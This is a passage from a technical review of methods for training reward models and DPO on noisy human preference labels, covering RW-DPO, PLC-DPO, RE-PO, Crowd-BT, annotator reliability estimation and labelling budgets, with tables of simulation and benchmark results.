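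The relative error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true reward coefficients, divided by the size of the true ones. The columns for random and feature-dependent flips average over flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.162 | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| Shared-rate likelihood | 0.311 | 0.385 | 0.530 |
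| Discarding the worst-fitting labels | 0.722 | 0.410 | 0.560 |
| Absolute-value shifts | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.536 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.381 | 0.526 |
| Plain loss with the true labels | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.167 |

RW-DPO had the lowest error of the robust methods in every column. Its lead over the shared-rate likelihood on flipped data was consistent across repetitions but only about 1%. With 10% random flips, the shared-rate likelihood was better, at 0.212 against 0.227. It also estimated the direction of the reward slightly better under random flips, unsurprisingly, since it is the correct model for such flips.

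The advantage on clean data is larger and probably more useful, because a user rarely knows how many labels are wrong. RW-DPO leaves every label the model supports at full weight, so it has little effect when few labels look suspect. Luo and colleagues attribute some rival methods' higher errors to the fact that those methods assume a positive flip rate. A shared rate of zero would have reproduced the plain loss, so the comparison also depends on which rates were available.

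As with R3M, the tuning favoured the new method. RW-DPO was tuned over 18 combinations of its two constants, while each rival had three to seven settings. When Luo and colleagues fixed the saturation weight at 0.005 and tuned only six cuts, RW-DPO's average errors rose to 0.393 and 0.531, and it no longer beat the shared-rate likelihood on either kind of flip. That restriction also rules out reversal, so it is hard to separate the benefit of reversal from the benefit of more tuning options. Either way, giving each label its own weight improved little on a single, well-chosen error rate.

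Feature-dependent flips remained a serious problem for every method. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO reduced the error in the reward's direction from 0.42 radians to 0.38, compared with 0.15 for the true labels. At 40%, every method had an error of about one radian.

RW-DPO was much better at identifying wrong labels when the errors were obvious. In another set of simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only comparisons with a true reward difference of at least 3.5.

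| Method | Flips flagged | Swamping | Flags that were flips | Direction error (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value shifts | 99% | 35% | 19% | 0.121 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 0.111 |
| Discarding the worst-fitting labels | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.095 |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.092 |

RW-DPO wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels, compared with 15% for PLC-DPO and 35% for the absolute-value shift model. The difference is partly because the methods define a flag differently. RW-DPO flags a label when its weight is below 1, the shift model when its shift is nonzero, and PLC-DPO when a flip is the most likely of its three states. The shift model gives nonzero shifts even to some labels that are more likely right than wrong under the model, so a high rate is almost inevitable. The much simpler method of discarding the worst-fitting labels wrongly flagged even fewer correct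 labels than RW-DPO, but it did badly when all the labels were correct, with an error of 0.722.

RW-DPO flagged 70% of the flips when they could occur at differences as small as 1.5, and 98% when they required a difference of at least 4.5. Luo and colleagues also prove limits on how many flips any method can find.

With the settings from the worked example (c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3), RW-DPO fully reversed 27% of the flipped labels when the minimum difference was 1.5 and 85% when it was 4.5. It reversed at most 0.05% of the correct labels. Tuning for the best predictions usually led to down-weighting instead, because wrongly reversing even a few correct labels harms predictions more than reversing flipped ones helps.

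### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Luo and colleagues used clean validation data to tune the methods they compared, except in the test of full reversal. They set aside 20% of the comparisons (400 or 1,600) with their true labels and gave each method the settings that best predicted those labels. To do this, a real project would need labels much more reliable than its training data, for example from several careful annotators per comparison.

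Ordinary held-out labels are a poor substitute because they contain the same kinds of errors. Suppose the true reward difference is 2 and 10% of labels are flipped. A model with the correct difference has an average loss of 0.518 on held-out labels, while a model that makes no correction for the flips and shrinks the difference to 1.42 has a lower loss of 0.494. She and Owen also reject ordinary cross-validation, because a large prediction error can mean either a bad fit or an outlier. They instead use the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the fit against the number of flagged observations, but their version assumes continuous measurements with Gaussian noise.

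Accuracy is a safer measure than loss if the flips are random. If a model's accuracy on clean labels is a and the flip rate e is below one half, its expected accuracy on noisy labels is e + (1 − 2e)a, so the better model still scores higher. At a flip rate of 20%, a gain of five points on clean labels shrinks to three points on noisy ones, so detecting it takes a larger validation set. But accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. And if the validation labels share a bias with the training labels, the model that has learned the bias scores higher.

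A user can also start from an assumed share of wrong labels. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* shows how to convert a guess about the number of nonzero coefficients into the strength of a prior, and warns that common defaults leave more coefficients large than people expect. Zheng and colleagues' prior on demonstrations has the same problem. For labels, the user can adjust the penalty until it flags roughly the assumed share, as Tibshirani did. Luo and colleagues suggest checking how many labels RW-DPO reverses. If it reverses many more than could plausibly be wrong, it is probably reversing correct ones.

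With no clean data, a fixed moderate setting is reasonable. Luo and colleagues tried three cuts without tuning and set the saturation weight to 0.005 so that RW-DPO never reversed a label.

| Setting | 10% random flips | 30% random flips | Average, random flips | Average, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.364 | 0.728 | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| c = 1.25 | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.524 | 0.580 |
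| c = 1 | 0.277 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.577 |
| c = 0.85 | 0.409 | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.644 |

Under random flips, c = 1 gave on average about three fifths of the improvement from full tuning on clean data. At a flip rate of 10%, the smallest cut did worse than no correction, so a larger cut suits users who expect few errors.

Another check is to flip a small random share of the labels and see how many the method flags. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting both detection and swamping in such tests, and call swamping "the quantity that decides whether a correction procedure is usable". On real data, the measured swamping rate overstates the true rate if some of the flagged original labels were already wrong. The test also covers only random flips, so a setting that finds them may still miss a bias that annotators share.

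## Estimating the reliability of crowdworkers and of their votes

One comparison gives little evidence about its own reliability, but a crowdworker may label hundreds of comparisons. If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can estimate each person's reliability from all their labels. Statisticians worked out the equations for this in 1979, and recent methods use them to weight labels in DPO.

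### How the labels are collected

MultiPref is the most useful public dataset for estimating reliability because it identifies its annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs of responses with four labels each, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The 227 annotators gave about 184 labels each on average. Roughly a quarter of the labels are ties.

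Most datasets offer less information for estimating reliability. HH-RLHF has one label per comparison and no annotator identities. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) had up to five people rate each response, but any two of its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely worked on the same items, and the public data don't link ratings to annotators.

*HelpSteer2* measured agreement between annotators with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 by removing annotators who often disagreed with others and keeping only the three most similar answers for each item. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which uses the same kind of selection, reports 0.890.

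These figures partly reflect how the annotations were selected. If five people choose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three of them always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar answers would turn pure noise into perfect agreement. On the finer scales that NVIDIA used, the selection still inflates agreement, but by less. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual annotations and found diverging preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2's comparisons and about 39% of MultiPref's.

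### What agreement measures

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) studies a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and includes expert labels for some of the same comparisons. The table lists their results alongside those of the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

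| Who labelled the same comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two MT-Bench labellers, ties left out | 81% |
| Two MT-Bench labellers, ties included | 63% |
| Two experts, Chatbot Arena | 79–90% |
| A visitor and an expert, Chatbot Arena | 72–83% |
| One person, three days apart | 68% |

The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they make errors. If every comparison has a right answer and two annotators independently get it wrong with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 81% then implies that each is wrong 11% of the time, and the 68% agreement between people's repeated judgements would imply 20%.

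But 81% agreement could also arise with no flipped labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two people who faithfully report their preferences disagree 21% of the time when the true reward difference is 2, so we can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether workers were careless or the responses were close in quality.

Close calls and labeller mistakes both seem to be common. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with the human labellers rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, so many disagreements were close calls. When the researchers showed labellers a GPT-4 judgement that differed from their own, the labellers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some may have deferred to GPT-4, but others had presumably missed something.

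*Chatbot Arena* attributes most disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer. Visitors' rate of agreement with experts was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than experts' rate of agreement with each other, mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Of these figures, that gap comes closest to measuring how many more errors a crowd makes than experts do.

Other evidence of careless work is more direct. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 paid judgements for reasons that included failed attention checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each annotator's scores on pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these pairs. However, the prompts were not identical, and people who use a numerical scale inconsistently may still choose consistently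 between two responses.

### How many labels are wrong

Papers on robust training often put the share of wrong labels at 20–40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the source of this figure, and it collected ten noise rates from earlier work. Nine of the ten measure how often AI judges or reward models disagreed with people, so they count the AI's mistakes as well as the annotators'.

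The only figure for human labellers is 19–37%, which Gao and colleagues describe as the share of noisy preferences from crowd workers. It comes from subtracting the two MT-Bench agreement rates in the table from 100%. The MT-Bench labellers were experts by that study's definition, not ordinary crowdworkers, and the 37% includes every case in which one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. The 20–40% range therefore measures disagreement, and the share of flipped labels could be much lower.

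The exact noise rate may matter less than the same paper's abstract suggests. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by 30 points, the drop cited in the abstract, only at noise rates above 40%. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

More recently, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check labels in HH-RLHF. They showed it pairs of similar comparisons whose labels seemed to conflict and asked whether either label was wrong. Gemini flagged the labels of 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen training comparisons as wrong, and 18.4% of a random sample from the test set.

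These rates are uncertain, because AI judges disagree with each other about as much as people do. When Song and colleagues repeated the test-set audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, any two of the three models gave the same verdict on only 60–68% of comparisons. Gemini had marked 191 test labels as wrong, and all three models agreed that the label was wrong in only 38 of those cases. If the same fraction held for random comparisons, all three models would mark about 4% of labels as wrong. The error rate in HH-RLHF could therefore plausibly be from 4% to 18%, depending on how clear a mistake must be to count.

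### From patient records to Crowd-BT

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes when compiling patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The E-step of its expectation-maximization algorithm computes the probability of each possible true answer from the current error rates. The M-step re-estimates each observer's error rates, treating those probabilities as fractional counts.

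Suppose an annotator with reliability 0.9 prefers response A, and two annotators with reliability 0.6 prefer B. The votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, A is better with probability 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

It may seem surprising that anyone can learn these reliabilities without knowing a single right answer. The information comes from how often people agree. If two annotators have reliabilities η₁ and η₂ and make independent errors, then

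P(they agree) = 1/2 + (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1)/2

Three annotators give three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to estimate each annotator's reliability. For example, rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, assuming that people are right more often than wrong. Two annotators give only one rate, which isn't enough to determine two reliabilities.

This approach requires multiple people to label the same items. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a platform which collects preferences from its own users can't freely do this, because it can't send one user's prompts to others. The alternative is to check annotators against a model that predicts the right answer from everyone's labels.

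Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this for comparisons with a method called Crowd-BT. Each item has a score s and each annotator a reliability η. If an annotator reports that item i beats item j, the probability of that label is

P(reported label) = η σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η)(1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This model replaces the shared error rate in the likelihood with a separate rate, 1 − η, for each annotator. If an annotator's η is below 0.5, their labels count as evidence for the opposite preference. Annotators no longer need to label the same pairs, because the scores link their judgements. For example, someone who ranks A over B and B over C conflicts with someone who ranks C over A, even though they labelled no pair in common.

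The Crowd-BT algorithm alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities. It also adds a virtual item that every real item beats once and loses to once, which keeps the scores finite. It can't score an item that nobody has compared. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* uses the items' attributes as well as the judgements. A reward model goes further and computes the score from the text itself.

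Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgements from 624 crowdworkers about which of two documents was harder to read. It ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. A version that scaled each annotator's margins, as α does in the demonstration models, got 68.6%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 66.9%, probably because it treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous vote. The gains from modelling annotators were small, but these annotators were already fairly good.

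### Priors and gold questions

Crowd-BT estimated that about half of those 624 people were perfectly reliable. This is probably an artefact of having only 20 labels per person on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfectly faithful annotator sometimes contradicts the scores. Anyone who happens to contradict them less often than the model predicts gets an estimated reliability of exactly 1.

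Reliability estimates can also be much too low for annotators who have labelled few comparisons. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted Dawid and Skene's model to MultiPref and found a tail of annotators with estimated reliabilities below 0.4. Most of them had labelled very few comparisons.

A prior on η makes such estimates less extreme. In the Bayesian version of Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues use a Beta prior. One of their settings, Beta(10, 1), is equivalent to having already seen ten correct labels and one wrong one. If an annotator's only two labels are clearly wrong, the estimate is 10/13, or 0.77, instead of 0. The prior has less effect on annotators with many labels. If half of an annotator's 100 labels are wrong, as expected from guessing, the estimate is 60/111, or 0.54.

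Gold questions (comparisons with known answers) provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues had 100 annotators compare 100 items, with ten labels on each of 400 pairs. They initialised Crowd-BT either by assuming that every annotator was perfect or by using each annotator's accuracy on five gold questions. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

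| Average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most annotators are wrong more often than right. Without gold questions, Crowd-BT returns almost the exact reverse of the correct ranking, since a reversed ranking fits the labels as well as the correct one.

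Five gold questions are too few to judge one annotator, since someone who guesses gets at least four right 19% of the time. But across 100 annotators, they are easily enough to show whether the ranking is reversed. When most annotators were better than chance, as one would normally expect, the gold questions made no difference here.

### RE-PO step by step

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) replaces Crowd-BT's item scores with a language model that is being trained. Let η be the annotator's reliability, and let p = σ(m) be the probability the model gives to the reported winner. In DPO, m is the usual margin. For losses that don't define a probability, RE-PO constructs one from the difference between the losses for the two possible labels.

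The first step computes the posterior probability that the label is correct:

q = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

Suppose the model gives the reported winner a probability of 0.1. For an annotator with reliability 0.8, q = 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. For one with reliability 0.95, q = 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68. RE-PO therefore treats the label as probably wrong if it came from the first annotator and probably right if it came from the second.

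The second step updates the language model with q held fixed. Each label contributes

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is the cDPO loss with 1 − q in place of the fixed error rate. The gradient weight is q − p, as in the shared-rate likelihood, but q now depends on who gave the label.

| Model's probability for the reported winner | Plain DPO weight | η = 0.8: posterior | η = 0.8: weight | η = 0.95: posterior | η = 0.95: weight |
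|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

When q is near zero, the loss reverses direction and pushes the model towards the true preference only if the annotator's reliability is below one half. Cao and colleagues omit this condition. For annotators better than chance, the weight stays positive, as it does under the shared-rate likelihood. In the example with η = 0.8, the update raises p from 0.1 towards 0.31.

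The third step sets each annotator's reliability to the average q of that person's labels. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to one response being better in each of ten comparisons, and an annotator chooses that response in seven. Starting from η = 0.8, the average q is 0.77. Repeating the calculation with the new reliability gives 0.76, and the estimate converges to 0.75. This is higher than the 70% agreement rate because the calculation allows for a 10% chance that the response the model favours is the worse one.

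Averaging over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so RE-PO uses a moving average over small batches:

new η = 0.9 × old η + 0.1 × average q of the annotator's labels in the batch

The starting value, 0.9 in the main experiments, acts as a temporary prior and keeps 35% of its weight after ten updates. The drawback is that the moving average also discounts old labels. If each batch contains one label from a given person, the estimate effectively averages about 19 labels, however many the person has given. If the person's true reliability is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate could then be as high as 0.09.

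### Recovering known reliabilities

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the annotator update converges to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities already match the true preferences, at least some of which must differ from one half. The likelihood is then a concave function of η with a single peak, and each update moves η towards it. In practice, however, the model has to learn the preferences from the same doubtful labels.

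They also tested how well the method recovers annotators' reliabilities, using a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and labels derived from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. They treated GPT-4o's judgements as the truth. In one experiment they added random errors to a single annotator's labels. In another they simulated two annotators, each with a copy of the dataset, and added errors only to the second one's labels. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities in both experiments. In the second, the first annotator's estimate stayed steady while the other's fell.

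This simulation is an easier problem than a real crowd. Each simulated annotator had a whole dataset's worth of labels, whereas MultiPref's annotators average 184 each. The added errors were random, and one of the two annotators stayed as reliable as the original data throughout.

### Results on MultiPref

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, whose preference labels come from real people. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on it with plain DPO and with RE-PO's version of DPO. They then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

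| Model and measure | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B, raw | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, raw | 39.3% | 44.4% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the length-controlled gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points, so they don't depend on one judge's taste.

It is less clear that knowing which annotator gave each label produced the gains. Cao and colleagues don't report a run on MultiPref with a single reliability shared by all annotators, or with the annotators' identities shuffled. RE-PO also improved on DPO on data without identities, by 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama on the length-controlled measure. Down-weighting surprising labels could therefore explain most of the improvement on MultiPref.

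Most of the 227 estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower, whatever the starting value. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main group moved closer to 1 and became narrower. The estimates in that group therefore partly reflect the starting value the researchers assumed, although by their theorem it shouldn't matter once the estimates have converged.

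Huang and colleagues estimate much lower reliability for the same 227 people, averaging 0.646, with most values between 0.5 and 0.8. Part of the difference arises because their method, RGPO, defines reliability differently. It allows three answers (A, B or tie) and averages each annotator's accuracy over the three, so guessing scores 0.33 instead of 0.5. RGPO also compares annotators only with each other, while RE-PO compares them with a language model that trains on their labels, and once the model begins to fit an annotator's labels, that annotator will look reliable. Neither method's estimate should be read as the share of an annotator's labels that are correct.

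RGPO offers a better test of whether using estimated reliabilities improves on a baseline that pools votes with equal weight. It uses Dawid and Skene's equations to infer the preferred response, drops comparisons where a tie is most likely, and gives less weight to those on which reliable annotators disagree. With DPO and Llama 3 8B, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, one score rose by 1.1 points and the other fell by 1.1.

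Most of the gain for Llama came from the inferred labels. Using those labels without further weighting gave win rates of 37.5% and 45.4%. Using the weighting with equally pooled labels gave 35.8% and 42.5%, no better overall than plain DPO. However, RGPO also classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for equal pooling, so it trained on fewer ambiguous cases. Removing comparisons on which annotators reported low confidence gave 36.1% and 45.2%, which suggests that filtering explains some of the benefit.

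### When annotator identities are missing

Without annotator identities, RE-PO treats all labels as the work of one virtual annotator, which reduces it to a single error rate for the dataset. Cao and colleagues call this reasonable because a pool of annotators produces correct labels at their average reliability. That is true of the pool as a whole, but a single rate doesn't show which labels deserve more trust.

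Suppose half the labels come from an annotator with reliability 0.95 and half from one with reliability 0.65, for an average of 0.8. When the model gives the reported winner a probability of 0.1, the virtual annotator's label has a gradient weight of 0.21. If the annotators' identities were used, the weight would be 0.58 for a label from the better annotator and 0.07 for one from the worse annotator.

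One can also express the loss in labels. For two outputs of nearly equal reward, a label with reliability η carries (2η − 1)² times as much information about the reward difference as a perfectly reliable label. The same factor determines how much extra data rDPO needs. It is 0.36 at the average reliability of 0.8, but averages 0.45 when calculated separately for each of the two annotators. Knowing who gave each label is therefore as useful as having 25% more labels. If half the annotators are perfect and half guess, it is as useful as having twice as many. If all annotators are about equally reliable, knowing their identities adds almost nothing.

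On HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues substituted a rating's position in each item's list of ratings for the annotator's identity, which gave them six "annotators" with estimated reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.70. About 1,000 people produced the ratings, so each position mixes the work of many. Scoring patterns differ between positions, but this could reflect the items as much as the people, for example if harder items received more ratings. RGPO still raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by 3.0 points on these data, slightly more than on MultiPref, where the identities are real. This is another reason to doubt that the gains come mainly from knowing individual annotators.

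### Repeat labels or more comparisons

A project with a fixed budget can buy several labels for each comparison or one label for each of many comparisons. The same measure of information gives a first answer about which is better. The table shows this information in units of one perfectly reliable label, for outputs of nearly equal reward. It assumes that the reliabilities are known and that annotators who see the same comparison make independent errors about one true preference.

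| Annotators' reliability | Three comparisons, one label each | One comparison, three labels | One comparison, majority vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Collecting several labels per item wastes most of the labelling budget when annotators are good, because the extra labels only confirm the first. It wastes little of the budget when annotators are poor, because the second and third labels are then nearly as useful as the first.

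Chen and colleagues' simulations also favoured single labels. They spent the same 4,000 labels in three ways, with annotators whose average reliability was 0.67.

| Use of 4,000 labels | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Correlation of estimated and true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 85% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80% | 89% | 0.95 |
| 200 pairs, twenty labels each | 75% | 80% | 0.97 |

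Fitting a model to one label per pair ordered far more items correctly than collecting repeated labels did, and the reliability estimates were almost as good. But there were only 100 items, so with single labels each item appeared in about 80 pairs, and the items' scores could be used to check every annotator. In language model data, a response usually appears in only one or a few comparisons, so the check has to rely on the reward model generalising from other prompts, which is much weaker evidence early in training or on unusual topics.

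Repeat labels can also expose an unreliable annotator when the reward model is wrong, as long as the other annotators don't share the same error. The table doesn't capture this advantage. A sensible compromise is to give most comparisons one label and have several people label a small common set. Chen and colleagues suggest that when no expert is available, pairs from such data can serve as gold questions if more than ten people voted on them and at least 90% agreed.

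A project can also choose pairs and annotators while it collects labels. The Bayesian version of Crowd-BT picks the pair and annotator whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the scores and about that annotator's reliability. When Chen and colleagues ignored the value of learning about reliability, accuracy in simulations rose quickly but later fell, because too many pairs went to bad annotators. On the reading task, the method reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) also addresses how to spend a limited labelling budget. Both papers study how to rank a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so new prompts are more valuable than in these studies.

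## Fitting reliabilities while a neural network trains

Few preference datasets identify their annotators or include gold questions, so most robust methods estimate a label's reliability from the margin of the network being trained on it. The margin determines the label's weight, and training on the weighted labels changes later margins. This loop helps when the network already ranks comparisons correctly, but when the ranking is wrong, it may discount the labels that would correct the network and increase the network's confidence in the error, which *PLC-DPO* calls self-confirmation.

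Suppose the network learns a pattern from common prompts and applies it to a rare topic where it is wrong, giving the correct labels there a margin of −2. In ordinary training, each of those labels contributes a gradient with weight 0.88 that corrects the error, and the network can learn the exception. If a method reverses the labels, each contributes a gradient with weight 0.12 that reinforces the error instead.

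### How margins change during training

DPO margins all start at zero and take a while to become informative. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out how close a DPO model must be to its final state before its loss reliably separates a correct label from a flipped one. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and, before any flips, people choose the better response 60% of the time. A fully trained DPO model then gives a correct label a probability of 0.54 and a flipped one 0.46. If these probabilities are still off by 0.04, the model can rate the two labels as equally likely or rank them in the wrong order. When people choose the better response 98% of the time, the probabilities must be off by 0.19 for this to happen. Flipped labels therefore become detectable much earlier in training when one response is clearly better than when the two are similar in quality.

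Waiting too long to fit the reliabilities makes flipped labels look correct. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on earlier findings that deep networks learn general patterns before they fit the noise in their data. Once a network has memorised a flipped label, that label has a positive margin, just as a correct one would. The margins should be most useful after the network has learned the general patterns but before it memorises the noise.

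Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO on a language model with 10–30% of labels flipped, and its flags were more accurate after two epochs (passes over the data) than after one. The share of flagged labels that had really been flipped rose from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate, while random flagging would have given 10–30%. Longer training may not explain the whole rise, because the one-epoch runs seem to have used a lower cutoff, which flags more labels. But memorisation had evidently not hidden all the flips by the second epoch.

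Margins also grow as training continues. Suppose they follow a normal distribution whose mean is half its standard deviation, and a method flags every label with a margin below −1. If the standard deviation is 1, the method flags 7% of labels. Doubling every margin raises this to 16%, and quadrupling them raises it to 23%, although the order of the labels hasn't changed. Down-weighting speeds up this growth because the labels the model contradicts no longer keep the margins small.

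Finally, reversing every label fits the data exactly as well as trusting every label, as in the earlier examples with negative α and Crowd-BT. The same is true within any group of comparisons that the network can rank independently of the rest. Even if a large majority of labels elsewhere in the dataset are correct, training can therefore still reverse the labels on a rare topic where the network started out wrong.

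### Warm-up, standardisation and fixed weights

The usual protection against a bad start is to train normally first. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues fitted plain DPO to completion before estimating any weights. For the language model, they ran plain DPO for only the first 7% of updates (43 of 621). If most labels are correct and the errors are random, this first fit tends to favour the correct labels.

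A warm-up fails when the errors follow a pattern the network can learn. Luo and colleagues give the example of labels flipped exactly where a biased rule disagrees with the true preference. Clear-cut labels then follow the biased rule everywhere, even if only a minority are wrong. The ordinary fit moves towards the biased rule, and RW-DPO stays near that rule because the flipped labels match the network's predictions.

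RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both standardise the margins, which corrects for their growth. In the bell-curve example, a threshold one standard deviation below zero flags 7% of labels at every stage. For the language model, RW-DPO computes its robust standard deviation from the 2,000 most recent margins, excluding the current batch. PLC-DPO uses running averages of the mean and variance.

If a method mixes the loss for the reported label with the loss for its reverse, using weights that depend on the margin, a third safeguard is to keep the gradient from passing through those weights. At a margin of +3 nearly all the weight is on the reported label, and at −3 nearly all of it is on the reverse. The mixed loss is about 0.05 in both cases, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero. If the gradient passed through the weights, the network could lower its loss by becoming confident in either direction.

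A stop-gradient, which treats the weights as constants during each update, removes this shortcut. The network can still drift the same way over many updates, because each new margin sets the next weights. For methods that derive their weights from a likelihood, such as RE-PO, holding the weights fixed doesn't change the gradient.

### PLC-DPO step by step

PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, combines all three safeguards with a limit on the strength of each correction. It assumes that every comparison is in one of three states: clean, where the label is right; flip, where the label is reversed; or tie, where neither response deserves a strong preference.

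For each batch, the method computes the usual DPO margins m and standardises them to z. It then gives each state a score:

clean score = log(starting weight) + z/τ₁

flip score = log(starting weight) − z/τ₁

tie score = log(starting weight) − |z|/τ₂

Each state has its own fixed starting weight. The constant τ₁ sets how sharply the margin separates clean from flip, and τ₂ sets how quickly the tie score falls as the margin moves away from zero. A softmax turns the scores into three routing weights that sum to one. *PLC-DPO* presents these weights as a rule for choosing a training action, not as calibrated probabilities.

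Each state has a loss:

clean loss = −log σ(m)

flip loss = −log σ(−m)

tie loss = log(1 + exp(|m|))

The tie loss pulls the margin towards zero from either side, with a gradient of magnitude at least one half however small the margin. The corrected loss is the average of the three losses, weighted by the routing weights.

The method then decides how far to apply the correction. It calculates a confidence C from the largest routing weight:

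C = ((largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3))^κ

final loss = (1 − γC) · plain DPO loss + γC · corrected loss

C is 0 when the three states are equally likely and 1 when one state has all the weight. The strength γ is zero during the warm-up and then rises to a maximum. The main experiments use τ₁ = 0.55, τ₂ = 1.15, κ = 0.8, a maximum γ of 0.85 and a warm-up of 7% of training. The table applies these settings to five labels after γ has reached its maximum, assuming equal starting weights and that the running averages of the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

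| Margin | Standardised margin | Clean / flip / tie | γC | PLC-DPO gradient weight | Plain DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | 0.99 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.11 / 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.09 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.00 / 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.62 |
| −3 | −4 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.95 |

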